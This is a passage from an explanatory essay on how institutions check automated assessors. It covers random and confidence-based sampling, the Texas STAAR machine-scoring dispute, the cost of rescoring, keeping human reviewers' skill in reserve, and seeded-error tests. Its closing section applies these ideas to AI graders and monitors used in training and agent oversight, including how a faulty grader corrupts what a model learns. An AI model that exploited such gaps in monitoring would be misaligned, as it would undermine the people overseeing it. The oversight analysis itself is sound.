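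The comparison will need repeating as the machine improves, because reviewers may stop looking for mistakes when they rarely find any. A reviewer who checks fifty cases a day would see about five mistakes a day if the machine is wrong once in ten cases, but only about one every four weeks if it is wrong once in a thousand. Singh and colleagues describe a model by Bastani and Cachon in which, as AI grows more reliable, paying people to stay vigilant becomes so expensive that a firm may prefer a less reliable system.

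## Choosing which cases to check again

Michigan had the resources to review about 63,000 fraud findings, but Australia could not review 5.5 million welfare debts. An institution in Australia's position has to rely on selective checking, in which people re-examine only some of the machine's decisions. It can choose cases at random, take those with the lowest confidence scores, look in groups where errors seem likely, or wait for complaints.

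### Random samples

A random sample gives a fair estimate of how often the machine is wrong, because every case has the same chance of selection. If the machine is wrong in a share p of cases, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1 percent and a sample of 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So if reviewers check 300 cases and find nothing wrong, the error rate is probably below 1 percent. Statisticians call the general shortcut the rule of three:

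highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases checked

If reviewers find no errors in a random sample of 300 essays, they can be 95 percent confident that the overall error rate is below about 1 percent. This limit is 3 divided by the sample size, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An error-free sample of 3,000 would lower the limit to 0.1 percent. The total number of cases hardly matters, so 300 essays are about as informative for a state's tests as for a city's. Reading 300 essays takes 15 hours at twenty an hour.

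Random sampling is weak at detecting errors that cluster. Suppose 5 percent of cases form a group in which 30 percent are wrong, and the machine makes no other mistakes. The overall error rate is 1.5 percent, and a random sample of 100 has about a 22 percent chance of including none of those errors (0.985¹⁰⁰). A sample of 300 would almost certainly include at least one, but typically only four or five, and a manager might accept a 1.5 percent error rate without noticing that the errors all came from the same group.

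The Massachusetts scoring fault was rarer still, affecting 1,400 of 750,000 essays. A random sample of 300 would have had a 57 percent chance of including none of the affected essays.

Random checks also correct few errors. If 150 of 10,000 cases are wrong, reviewing 300 at random fixes about four or five and leaves the rest uncorrected.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

The rule of three assumes that reviewers notice every error they read. If they notice only 70 percent, finding no errors in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.4 percent instead of 1 percent.

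Reviewers may well miss more errors when errors are scarce. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner, and because "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, stopping early seldom seems to lead to a mistake.

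This low-prevalence effect may be weaker for reviewers with time to reconsider. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that it largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests many misses were hasty responses rather than failures to see. Reading a benefit claim also differs from scanning an image. Still, reviewers probably miss a larger share of errors in a random sample, where nearly everything is fine, than in a set of suspicious cases.

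One way around this is to hide the machine's decision. When Texas sends a student's answer to a human scorer, it leaves out the computer's score. The scorer just marks the answer, so it doesn't matter how rarely the computer is wrong. But this takes as long as ordinary marking, and the disagreements include many that two careful people would also have had.

### Confidence scores

Texas checks both a random selection of answers and those machine-scored with low confidence on its state tests, STAAR. It began machine scoring in December 2023, after a change in the law greatly increased the amount of writing on the tests. According to *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (Fifteenth Court of Appeals, 2025), students wrote about 15.8 million answers in 2024, and the state had to score and report them within 21 days.

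On Texas's STAAR tests, a scoring engine marks every answer written in English. People then rescore at least a quarter of these answers, and their scores replace the engine's. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that people get a random share, plus answers that are unusual or have low confidence scores. People score all the tests written in Spanish.

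The contractor produces confidence scores by checking whether the engine's marks match those people have already given, then fitting a statistical model that predicts a match from patterns in the engine's output. Answers with roughly the lowest tenth of confidence scores go to people. In spring 2024 the share was about 16 percent because two versions of the engine each flagged answers. The table, from the Texas Education Agency's technical report, covers short answers on that spring's reading tests.

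| | Engine and human gave the same score | Two humans gave the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| Low-confidence answers | 72.5% | 78.9% |

The answers selected using confidence scores were harder to score than those in the random sample. The engine disagreed with people more than twice as often on them, and the human scorers also disagreed with each other more.

Checking only low-confidence answers would also have missed most of the disagreements between the engine and a human scorer. At these rates, the two would disagree on about 130 of every 1,000 short answers. Roughly 180 of the 1,000 would have low confidence scores, but these would include only about 50 of the disagreements, leaving 80 among answers the engine had not marked as doubtful. This is a rough estimate from averages across 16 questions, and many of those 80 are differences of opinion rather than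 errors.

Drift makes this worse because the confidence model learns from past mistakes. If students start handing in the kind of polished chatbot essay that ETS's engine overrated, the confidence model can give the inflated marks high confidence, so the essays never reach a reviewer. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, drift raised the errors among the 900 unflagged ones from 20 to 60, while the flagged essays looked the same. A random sample of 300 from a larger batch of unflagged essays would make the change easy to notice, because it would contain about 7 errors before the drift and 20 after.

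Texas reduces the risk by rebuilding the engine and its confidence model on live answers each time. But according to the agency's report, the 2024 rebuild relied mostly on answers that two human scorers had agreed on, which are presumably easier to score than average. For the grade 10 essay, the contractor fitted the confidence model to only 376 essays, though students had submitted 458,000.

### Groups where errors cluster

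An institution can also group cases by something it already knows, such as the grade, the question or the date, and check some from each group. If 30 percent of a group's cases are wrong, ten random cases from that group have a 97 percent chance of including at least one error. Checking ten cases from each of twenty equal groups takes 200 readings. A random sample of 100 from all the cases would include only about five from the bad group.

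Texas did something like this for seven groups of students, defined by sex, ethnicity, family income and whether they were still learning English. All but one of the questions met the agency's standards for every group. The exception, a short-answer question, fell short for boys and for students learning English.

This method misses any group that nobody thinks to define. The Texas engine automatically gives zero to an essay of fewer than nine words, for example, or one that mostly copies the question or reading passage. In spring 2024, about 10 percent of essays received an automatic zero, as did 16 percent of those in grade 3. No person checked them, and the random sample left them out. The rules are sensible and most of the zeros were probably right, but there were about 320,000 of them, so even a 1 percent error rate would affect 3,200 essays. Having people read a random 300 would give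 an estimate of the error rate at little cost.

Other groups need less checking. People read about 65,000 answers that the engine had flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary, and they gave a zero to at least 97 percent of those for each question. The agency is considering whether to stop sending these answers to people, though it would still be worth sending a small sample.

Rechecking a well-chosen group of cases can find errors that nobody has complained about. In September 2026 The Texas Tribune reported that Texas had reviewed exam questions that students answer by typing a word, number or short phrase. The state's experts might give credit for "ferst" instead of "first". Across more than 1.6 million exams, about 27,200 students gained marks, and nine schools' ratings rose. The scoring engine had not marked any of these answers, so the mistakes came from the original scoring rules.

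### Rescoring requests in Texas

Complaints bring in information that no sample can, because the person affected often knows something the institution doesn't. The Massachusetts fault was discovered because a teacher knew the student. But people seldom complain about a decision that wrongly favours them, and some never learn that they can complain.

In Texas, parents and school districts can ask for a person to rescore a written answer. Rescoring costs US$50, but the state waives the fee if the score rises, and the score cannot fall. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) gives the number of requests for the reading tests, and the Longview News-Journal reports the 2025 results.

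| Spring | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | Not given | Not given |
| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 by late July | About 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 | About 21% |

The 2024 figure may not be comparable with the others. Dallas alone said it sent in more than 4,600 answers that year, so the state and the district were probably counting different things.

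Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed the growth in requests to superintendents hearing about rescoring from each other and from the media. Requests rose by about 43,000 between 2025 and 2026, but successes rose by only about 7,100, about one for every six added requests. Districts were evidently sending in weaker cases as well as strong ones, which fits her explanation.

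As with YouTube's appeals, people chose which cases to send in, so a success rate of one in five doesn't mean that a fifth of all scores are too low. It doesn't show that the engine is faulty either. In the 2024 random sample, people and the engine gave different marks for the ideas in an essay about 46 percent of the time. Their averages were close, so people must have given the higher mark in roughly half of those cases, or about a fifth of all essays. If Texas had rescored essays at random and counted only the increases, it might have raised about the same share.

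Machines had originally given 58 percent of the scores that rose in 2026, and people had given the other 42 percent. Judging the machine by that split requires knowing how many machine-given and human-given scores the districts sent in, which the state's published figures do not include.

| If machines had scored this share of the requests | Machine scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
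| 50% | 24% | 17% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |

Machines gave about 72 percent of final scores in spring 2024. If requests in 2026 followed the same split, human scores were nearly twice as likely to rise as machine scores. The state sends the hardest answers to people, so this difference wouldn't prove that they are worse at scoring.

In 2025, Dallas submitted about 450 grade 3 tests for rescoring, and 85 percent received higher scores. In nearly 40 percent of cases, the score rose by at least four points out of ten. Across the state, scores rose on about 70 percent of the grade 3 tests submitted, compared with 28 percent of all tests submitted. Ordinary disagreement between markers is unlikely to produce such large increases so often. The automatic zeros are worth checking because they were most common in grade 3 the year before, but no published evidence connects them with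 these increases. The state could investigate by rescoring a random sample of the 2025 grade 3 essays, including some from districts that never complained.

### Who can afford to complain

Dallas submitted 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025, and 35 percent received higher scores. At $50 for each test whose score did not rise, the bill would be about $176,000, or $93 for every score that rose. At one high school, 22 of 59 scores rose, and seven students went from failing to passing. One of them could stay in an athletics class with the basketball team instead of taking remedial English.

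Arlington, another large district, submitted 4,370 requests that summer. Scores had risen on 25 percent of the grade 3 to 8 tests returned by early August and 16 percent of the high-school exams, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal*. A local television station put the cost at more than $200,000. That is close to the full fee for every request, so the final bill was probably lower, about $165,000 to $185,000 if those success rates held.

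The new scores also came too late for the school ratings the state published in August. In late July, the state told Arlington that a problem on the state's side would keep them out. The district appealed, and The Austin Chronicle reports that 38 of the district's schools received higher rating scores in December, almost halfway through the school year, and that some gained a letter grade.

Families are in a weaker position than districts. At the 2026 success rate, a parent who pays for a rescore has about a four in five chance of losing the $50. Ben Jones, the principal of the Dallas high school, said few parents there would take that risk because most students come from low-income families. A district can take the risk for them, but only about 250 of roughly 1,200 districts and charter networks did so in 2026, so a student's chance of a second reading depends partly on where they live.

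The $50 fee is also high compared with the cost of scoring. The state estimates that having people score everything would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. That is $1.30 to $1.70 for each answer that machines alone scored in 2024, or about $5 at most for the three written answers on a reading test. Handling requests one at a time costs more than this, but a $50 fee discourages many reasonable requests as well as frivolous ones.

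In 2026 the state also rescored essays for free when a student was one point short of the next performance level, according to Bot Mutiny. Choosing essays by score is much fairer than choosing them by who can pay. The rule still favours increases, since nobody rereads the essays of students who only just passed.

### The state's defence and the court ruling

The state says scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people and delay the results. The staffing claim is plausible, since people already score slightly more than a quarter of the answers and scoring all of them would take nearly four times the work. The cost estimate may be high, though. The state told The Austin Chronicle it had saved about $9.8 million between 2023 and 2024.

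Reports of the workforce's size vary widely. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that the state had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers the year before and now needed fewer than 2,000. The Austin Chronicle reported a reduction of almost 10,000, from about 15,000. By either count, roughly two-thirds of the scorers had gone, and the state would need them first if it returned fully to human scoring.

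Officials point out that rescoring changed less than 0.5 percent of written answers on the 2026 reading tests, as San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reported. Districts and parents filed only about two requests for every 100 students tested, so the figure mostly reflects how few people asked and is not an error rate.

The state's random sample is its best evidence on the complaint that started the controversy. In December 2023, when machines first scored the tests, roughly eight in ten written answers on one high-school English exam received zero. The share was about a quarter the previous spring, when humans scored the tests, according to *STAAR test scores are low as we all knew they would be*, a page from the teachers' union Texas AFT. The state replied that most students who take the December tests are retaking them after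 a low score. That doesn't explain a sharp rise in zeros in Lewisville, a district where some students take the test for the first time in December.

In the spring 2024 random sample, however, the engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than people did in all eight grades. That is good evidence that the engine doesn't generally mark students down, but it doesn't cover the December tests or the automatic zeros.

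The 2025 court ruling was narrower than either side might have hoped. The districts had sued to stop the state from publishing its 2024 school ratings, and the court had to decide whether the education commissioner had exceeded his legal powers. State law does not say whether people or machines should score the tests. The districts called no testing experts. The state called several, including Andrew Ho of Harvard, who testified that automated scoring did better than a second human reader would. In the figures for short answers, it did slightly better. Ho also sits on the committee that advises the state on its tests. The court considered the committee independent because nobody had shown that the commissioner controlled it.

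The court was right that a handful of strange results among millions of tests proves very little. But outsiders can hardly gather better evidence without data on things like rescoring requests and essay scores. The districts had asked for this data, and the majority refused to send the case back so that they could pursue it, though a dissenting judge would have let them.

### Correcting the overall figures

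A random sample can correct an average even when nobody can afford to correct the individual scores:

corrected average = machine's average for all cases + (human average − machine average in the sample)

On one grade 3 reading question worth two points, the Texas engine's scores averaged 0.91 in the 2024 random sample, about 0.1 points higher than the 0.81 average from people scoring the same 34,000 answers. Final scores on that question, which combined machine and human marks, averaged 0.87 across the state. They would have averaged about 0.81 if people had scored every answer.

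The correction doesn't identify which students received too many marks. It may also be wrong for an individual school, because the engine might score some schools too high and others too low. A random tenth would include only about nine answers to this question from a school with 90 third-graders, too few to calculate a separate correction for that school.

If reviewers also check suspicious cases, they have to weight the results. Suppose they read all 1,000 flagged essays in a batch of 10,000 and find 400 errors, then read a random 300 of the other 9,000 and find 7. Adding the results gives 407 errors in 1,300 essays, or 31 percent, which is far too high. The 7 errors represent about 210 among the unflagged essays, so the best estimate is 610 errors in 10,000, or about 6 percent. Because 7 is a small number, the true total could plausibly be from about 480 to 830. Reviewers could narrow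 that range only by reading more unflagged essays.

Complaints cannot support this kind of correction, because nobody knows what share of the errors led to one.

### When to restore the machine

If Texas's scoring engine doesn't match human scoring closely enough, the state pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores every affected answer. For short answers, the engine's rate of exact agreement with human scorers can be at most 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two human scorers. Texas also sets limits on large disagreements and on differences in average scores.

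These standards would catch a general decline but could miss a serious local fault. If the engine began to misscore 30 percent of a group that made up 5 percent of answers, overall agreement would fall by at most 1.5 points. The Massachusetts fault would have lowered it by about 0.2 points. An institution that withdrew its system over such a fault needs to know the cause and should run the repaired system on the cases that went wrong.

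The institution then needs a fresh random sample of recent cases, because a machine can do well on old test cases even after the incoming ones have changed. The sample should be larger than the rule of three suggests. Suppose the institution will accept an error rate of up to 1 percent, and the repaired machine's true rate is 0.5 percent. The 300 cases suggested by the rule would contain at least one error 78 percent of the time, so allowing no errors would usually mean rejecting a good machine. With 2,000 cases and up to 12 errors allowed, the same machine would pass about four times in five, while one with an error rate of 1 percent would pass only about one time in 25.

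The error limit for an automated assessor should depend on how well people do the same work. Demanding 99 percent accuracy from a machine makes little sense if human review is less accurate and has a growing backlog, unless the machine's errors are more harmful or harder to correct. For essays, the comparison should be with a mark that several people have agreed on.

The institution also needs separate results for the groups most likely to be harmed, and evidence that the machine's confidence scores match actual results again. Until the scores match, the machine may still be useful, but the institution should not use them to choose which cases people review. If the machine passes for only some groups, it can resume assessing their cases while people assess the rest.

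Random checks of high-confidence cases have to continue after the automated assessor is back in use, and the limit for withdrawing it again has to be set in advance. David DeMatthews, an education professor at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that his biggest worry about AI was monitoring over time, because "people stop checking".

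## How much human skill to keep in reserve

Regular checking also keeps reviewers in practice, which helps if they have to take over from the machine. But practice costs money, because the machine could usually decide the same cases faster. As the machine improves, its owner has less reason to pay for practice. Gan and Gan (2026) model this choice in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* and calculate how much skill an organisation needs to have before a failure begins.

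### How human and machine evidence add up

The model concerns one specified kind of error, which a person and an automated checker both look for in each case. Gan and Gan measure how well either can tell bad cases from sound ones with a standard score called the sensitivity index, or d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of bad cases that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the reviewer flags. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Fifty percent becomes 0, 5 percent becomes −1.645 and 95 percent becomes 1.645.

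A reviewer who catches 50 percent of errors with a 5 percent false-alarm rate has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. A reviewer who catches 79 percent with a 20 percent false-alarm rate has the same score. The second reviewer flags more cases but is no better at telling errors from correct cases. Anyone who flags cases at random scores zero, however many they flag.

When sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their scores add up:

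total d′² = untrained ability + human skill + machine

In one of Gan and Gan's examples, people with no training in the task contribute 0.25 and skill adds 2.46. The total is 2.71, the square of 1.645, so skilled reviewers catch half the errors unaided. Adding a machine that contributes 6.25 brings the total to 8.96, and the reviewers and machine together catch 91 percent of errors at the same false-alarm rate.

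Extra skill adds much less when the machine is good. The table shows what one more unit of skill would do for these reviewers, calculated with the formula.

| Machine's contribution to d′² | Errors caught | Errors caught with one more unit of skill |
|---|---|---|
| None, because it has failed | 50% | 61% |
| 2.25 | 72% | 79% |
| 6.25 | 91% | 93% |
| 16 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

An organisation that weighs the cost of practice against the harm from missed errors will therefore practise less after it buys a better machine. The managers in the model make this choice knowing that skill fades and that the machine will sometimes fail.

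### What happens when the machine fails

Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their machine. Each chooses the practice and training that minimise its total costs, including all the harm from missed errors. The machine is down a fifth of the time, with outages lasting about eight periods on average, and 15 percent of skill fades each period. Gan and Gan chose these numbers for illustration, so the results are not measurements of real reviewers.

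| Machine | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | 1 period later | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest machine stops routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the machine fails after working well for a long time, the staff catch 21.5 percent of errors, not far above the 12.6 percent that people untrained in the task would catch. They start rebuilding their skill at once, and after ten periods they are only about 6 points behind the staff of the organisation with the weakest machine.

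That recovery is optimistic, because training in the simulation takes effect in the next period, whereas American disability examiners typically train for a year. If each period represents a month, detection could stay near its lowest level for most of that year, or fall further.

The strongest machine is still the best choice overall. Over the long run, including failures, the organisation with the strongest machine misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. During failures alone, it misses more than the other organisation, 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent.

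Reviewers can also catch more errors immediately by flagging more cases. If the organisation with the strongest machine accepts a false-alarm rate of 20 percent instead of 5, the share of errors its reviewers catch when the machine first fails rises from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. In 10,000 cases with 100 errors, they would catch 29 more errors but wrongly flag 1,485 more sound cases, about 51 for each extra error caught. Handling those cases would lengthen the backlog for a team already short of review capacity.

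### Working out the reserve

Training that starts when the machine fails can't help with cases people must decide before it takes effect. Suppose the job requires a skill level of 1, 10 percent of skill fades each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure. A team that starts at 1 falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before help arrives. To have 1 left in the last of those periods, it must start with

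1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

The general rule is

starting skill = required skill ÷ (share that survives each period)^(periods until training helps − 1)

In the earlier example, catching half the errors takes a skill level of 2.46. A team that is only just at that level when the machine fails will be below it one period later. If 15 percent of skill fades each period and training takes four periods to help, the team needs to start at about 4.0, which is enough to catch 66 percent of errors.

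The same calculation works for staff numbers. Suppose an office loses 19 percent of its examiners a year, as American disability offices did on average, and takes 21 months to hire and train a replacement. If no replacements are already being hired or trained, the office would have to start with about 145 trained examiners to have 100 left after 21 months.

Recruits already in training reduce the reserve an institution needs. Practice during the failure also reduces it, but the calculation leaves this out. Essay markers who take over from a machine would get plenty of practice from the first day, so their skill might not fade at all. The calculation is a better guide to skills that people rarely use even when they work by hand.

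An institution may also need reserves for several different jobs. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose by 60 percent between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh up the reviews and help reach decisions, rose by only 32 percent, so submissions per area chair went from 11.6 to 14.1. Likewise, an exam board could hire enough markers and still lack the senior staff who check their marks.

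### A guaranteed minimum and what it costs

An organisation that minimises its expected costs gives little weight to rare failures, but a guaranteed minimum has to hold even when a rare failure happens. Meeting that minimum therefore often requires keeping more human skill than the cheapest policy would, even when the organisation pays for all the harm it causes.

Gan and Gan calculated the cost of always having enough skill to catch at least half the errors without the machine.

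| Machine | Lowest expected cost per period | Extra cost of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 1.835 | 0 |
| Middle | 1.203 | 0 |
| Strongest | 0.701 | 0.106 |

The minimum adds no cost with the two weaker machines because the cheapest policy already meets it. With the strongest machine, it raises the total cost by about 15 percent, to 0.807. That is still a third lower than with the middle machine, so the savings from the better machine could cover the reserve. A stricter minimum would cost more. Catching 90 percent of errors at the same false-alarm rate takes a skill level of 8.31, more than three times the level the organisation keeps with the middle machine.

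Organisations that bear only part of the harm from errors keep less human skill in reserve. With the middle machine, an organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors when the machine fails, compared with 50 percent for one that bears all of it. Welfare agencies are plausibly in this position, because much of the cost of a wrong debt falls on the person who has to repay it. Such an agency would keep too small a reserve if it minimised only its own costs.

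Setting a minimum also means managers don't have to predict how often the machine will fail or for how long. Average availability is a poor guide, because a machine that is down 20 percent of the time might fail for one period at a time or for eight. Once a failure begins, human skill is far more valuable if the failure is a long one.

Some institutions need little or no reserve. They may have a second, independent checker, or they may be able to delay decisions safely, as Services Australia could but online platforms can't.

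### When a better machine need not weaken the reserve

Gan and Gan's result depends on each extra piece of evidence helping less than the one before. Each extra piece can instead help more if the organisation's limit on false alarms is below about 2.3 percent. A reviewer may then flag a case only when the evidence is overwhelming, so a hint from the machine can be useless until human skill adds enough evidence to justify a flag. In such cases, a better machine can make human skill more valuable.

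The exception mostly applies to machines that catch few errors. With a false-alarm limit of 1 percent, it applies only when the machine detects between about 4 and 28.5 percent of errors. If the machine catches at least half the errors without skilled help, improving it still reduces the incentive to maintain human skill.

Skill can also complement the machine. A tool that finds a family's old records is more useful to a child welfare screener who knows what to look for, so improving the tool could justify more training. But if people and the machine rely on the same faulty records, their evidence is not independent, and adding the squares of their scores overstates how well they do together.

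If short exercises can keep reviewers skilled, an organisation can let the machine do the routine work and lose little. Gan and Gan cite a review in which medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. An organisation would also lose little if skills don't fade much without routine practice, but the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on this.

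Finally, people may contribute only when the machine fails. In that case, a better machine can't make their skill any less useful. Singh and colleagues base their model on workers like these.

### Whether employers have reason to keep people practised

Singh and colleagues distinguish an AI system's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). They consider workers who are worse than the AI, so involving them lowers output today but can build skill for later. If workers can't change employers, a more reliable AI gives the firm less reason to involve them, while a more capable one doesn't affect that reason. In Gan and Gan's model, however, a more capable machine does weaken the reserve, because people still contribute evidence while the machine works.

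A more reliable AI also makes human skill harder to maintain, because workers in the model learn partly by handling its failures. With one set of the paper's illustrative values, a firm whose AI fails 45 percent of the time must route about 57 percent of the work through people to keep their skill steady. By the same formula, the share rises to 92 percent if the AI fails 5 percent of the time. Scheduled practice with the AI switched off would greatly reduce this problem, because people could learn without waiting for a failure.

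If workers can't leave, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled, who are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level. If they can leave, jobs that build skill attract better applicants, and the firm may favour its most skilled workers instead. But a competitor can then hire those workers without having paid for their practice. In one example with two identical firms, the firm that keeps its workers practised earns 7.465 per worker, while the firm that doesn't earns 7.732.

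This result is only an example, and the main model assumes that every firm pays the same wage for the same skill. The incentive could still be a problem in exam scoring and content moderation, where contractors supply many of the reviewers. A contractor has little reason to keep reviewers ready for a return to human review if a rival might employ them by then.

### Proving that the skill is still there

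Clients who would pay for a reserve of skill may not be able to tell whether a firm has one. A polished audit or medical report no longer proves much about its signer if a machine could have written it. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, suggests that a firm could prove its skill by promising to pay damages when a machine error gets through. The promise costs less for a firm whose staff catch more errors.

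Suppose the machine gets 5 jobs in 100 wrong, and each error that gets through costs the firm €10,000. A firm whose skilled staff catch four of the five errors pays €10,000 per 100 jobs. A firm whose staff have lost their skill and catch only one pays €40,000. That €30,000 difference makes the promise hard for the second firm to copy.

A small firm can't credibly promise to pay more than it owns, so it may buy insurance. If an insurer covers 90 percent of the damages and charges both firms the same premium, their costs differ only in the 10 percent they still pay themselves. The gap shrinks to €3,000, and the second firm can afford to make the same promise. An insurer can restore the gap by inspecting training records, drills and staffing, and setting each premium accordingly.

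Bauer concludes that an insurer's money makes the promise more informative only if the insurer also inspects the firm. Insurance without inspection can weaken the incentive to keep skill, because skilled firms subsidise the others. Inspection can also make the promise unnecessary, since clients may learn the insurer's findings directly, for example from bid documents.

This is a theoretical argument with invented numbers, and it applies best to firms that compete for clients. A benefit claimant can't switch to a welfare agency whose caseworkers are in better practice. For public bodies, a regulator or outside auditor would have to do the inspecting.

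### Rules that already require practice

The United States already sets minimum amounts of practice for some jobs. Federal regulations (eCFR, *Subpart F—Licenses*) require nuclear reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. Seven 8-hour shifts are 56 hours, about a tenth of a full-time job. An exam marker who scored twenty essays an hour for 56 hours would mark 1,120 by hand each quarter.

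An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning, including a full tour of the plant and the required shift handovers. Because an operator could work every required shift without anything going wrong, operators also take an annual operating test and practise specified emergencies. They practise some every year, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, such as the failure of an automatic control system. They can use a simulator for events they can't practise at the plant.

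The details of the operator rules may change. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026) lists them among the rules the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is revising. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the commission proposed a broad overhaul in September to remove outdated requirements.

Airline pilots have a simpler minimum. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires at least three takeoffs and three landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, and those made in an approved simulator can count. Takeoffs and landings are important skills but only a small part of a flight, and the minimum doesn't measure how much pilots fly by hand in between.

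In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual flying. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a report by the U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew by hand and had not checked whether manual flying had increased. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure.

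The auditors visited nine airlines. Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One told pilots to hand-fly only in "low-threat" environments, though its managers said pilots rarely or never flew in such environments. An examiner said most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could during graded evaluations, to avoid mistakes.

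Asking pilots how much they practise would not have supplied the missing information. In a 2010 study described in the audit, 80 percent of 30 experienced airline pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but the pilots' average scores were below the FAA's standard when they flew with only basic instruments.

The FAA replied that it had always required training and evaluation of manual flying, and that a 2013 rule added manually flown arrivals and departures. The auditors objected that the FAA hadn't explained how it knew this would be enough. The audit is nearly eleven years old, so it doesn't describe current practice. But a regulator that relied on flight safety statistics alone could easily have missed a decline in manual skill, because automation was helping keep flights safe.

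Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules for people who check a machine's work. Reviewers would have to decide at least a set number of cases without the machine, take regular tests, and work under supervision if they fell behind. The institution would base the minimum on how many errors reviewers need to catch, rather than choosing a number of hours.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

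To find out how many errors its reviewers catch unaided, an institution can plant known errors in cases it has already verified. Copies of closed cases are safest, because nobody then receives a wrong decision as a result of the test. The test cases should resemble those that people would have to take over. If the machine is most likely to fail on a new kind of claim, testing reviewers on familiar claims will make them look better prepared than they are.

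Seeded errors test only for the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant. The accounting firm's staff, for example, would not have planted a missing depreciation difference, because they didn't know their software recorded those differences.

The institution can use the same cases to test the reviewers alone, the machine alone and the two together, as long as it counts false alarms as well as errors caught. In the earlier example, the reviewers' squared score is 2.71 and the machine's is 6.25, so together they should catch 91 percent of errors. If they catch only 80 percent at the same false-alarm rate, their combined squared score is about 6.2, no better than the machine's alone. The reviewers may be deferring to the machine, or both may be using the same evidence. If the machine gives only a pass or fail, some of the shortfall may come from the detail missing from its verdict. Repeating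 the machine's test on recent cases would also show whether its reliability has changed.

A test has to be fairly large to be useful. Suppose reviewers find 50 of 100 seeded errors and wrongly flag 5 of 100 sound cases. Their d′ is 1.645, with a standard error of about 0.25. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 32 to 68 percent. Using 400 sound cases narrows the range to between 37 and 63 percent. The extra sound cases help because five false alarms are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely.

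Two hundred cases are enough to distinguish this team from one that catches 90 percent of errors, but far too few to show skill fading from one period to the next. If 15 percent of the team's skill faded, its detection rate would fall from 50 to about 45 percent. The institution would need roughly 7,000 seeded errors and 7,000 sound cases in each of two tests to have an 80 percent chance of confirming that drop. After five periods without practice or training, the rate would fall to 31 percent, and about 400 of each per test would be enough. Pooling the team's results makes it easier to reach these sample sizes, but a pooled score won't show who needs training.

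How long a test takes depends on the work. A test of 200 essays takes 10 hours at twenty essays an hour. Recalculating 200 old welfare debts at the pace of Services Australia's second sampling exercise would take 300 to 900 hours, so an agency might have to test one step of the calculation instead of the whole.

A test in which half the cases are wrong will probably also overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Planting one error in every hundred cases would be more realistic, but a test with 100 errors would then need 10,000 cases. An institution could run such a test by hiding the errors among the cases that reviewers already decide without the machine to stay in practice. A team of 50 who each decided 50 such cases a week would get through 10,000 in four weeks.

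## What this means for the oversight of AI systems

Ten thousand cases would be a light workload for the automated assessors that AI developers use. These systems grade answers during training, score models on tests, review code, and monitor AI agents. People could take over some of this work fairly easily, but they could do only a small fraction of the rest.

### Four jobs and what people could take back

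Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and is rewarded for its better attempts. A simple program can check the answer to a sum, but another model often scores essays or advice. If people had to do that scoring instead, and a training run needed scores for a million answers, the work would take 50,000 hours at the twenty an hour assumed earlier for essays. Finishing in one 40-hour week would require 1,250 markers. Training would also have to wait while they scored each batch, because the model learns from those scores before it attempts the next batch of tasks.

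A wrong grade also does more damage in AI training than in a school, because the model learns from it. If developers discover late that a grader is faulty, they have to correct its old scores and may also have to throw away the training that relied on them.

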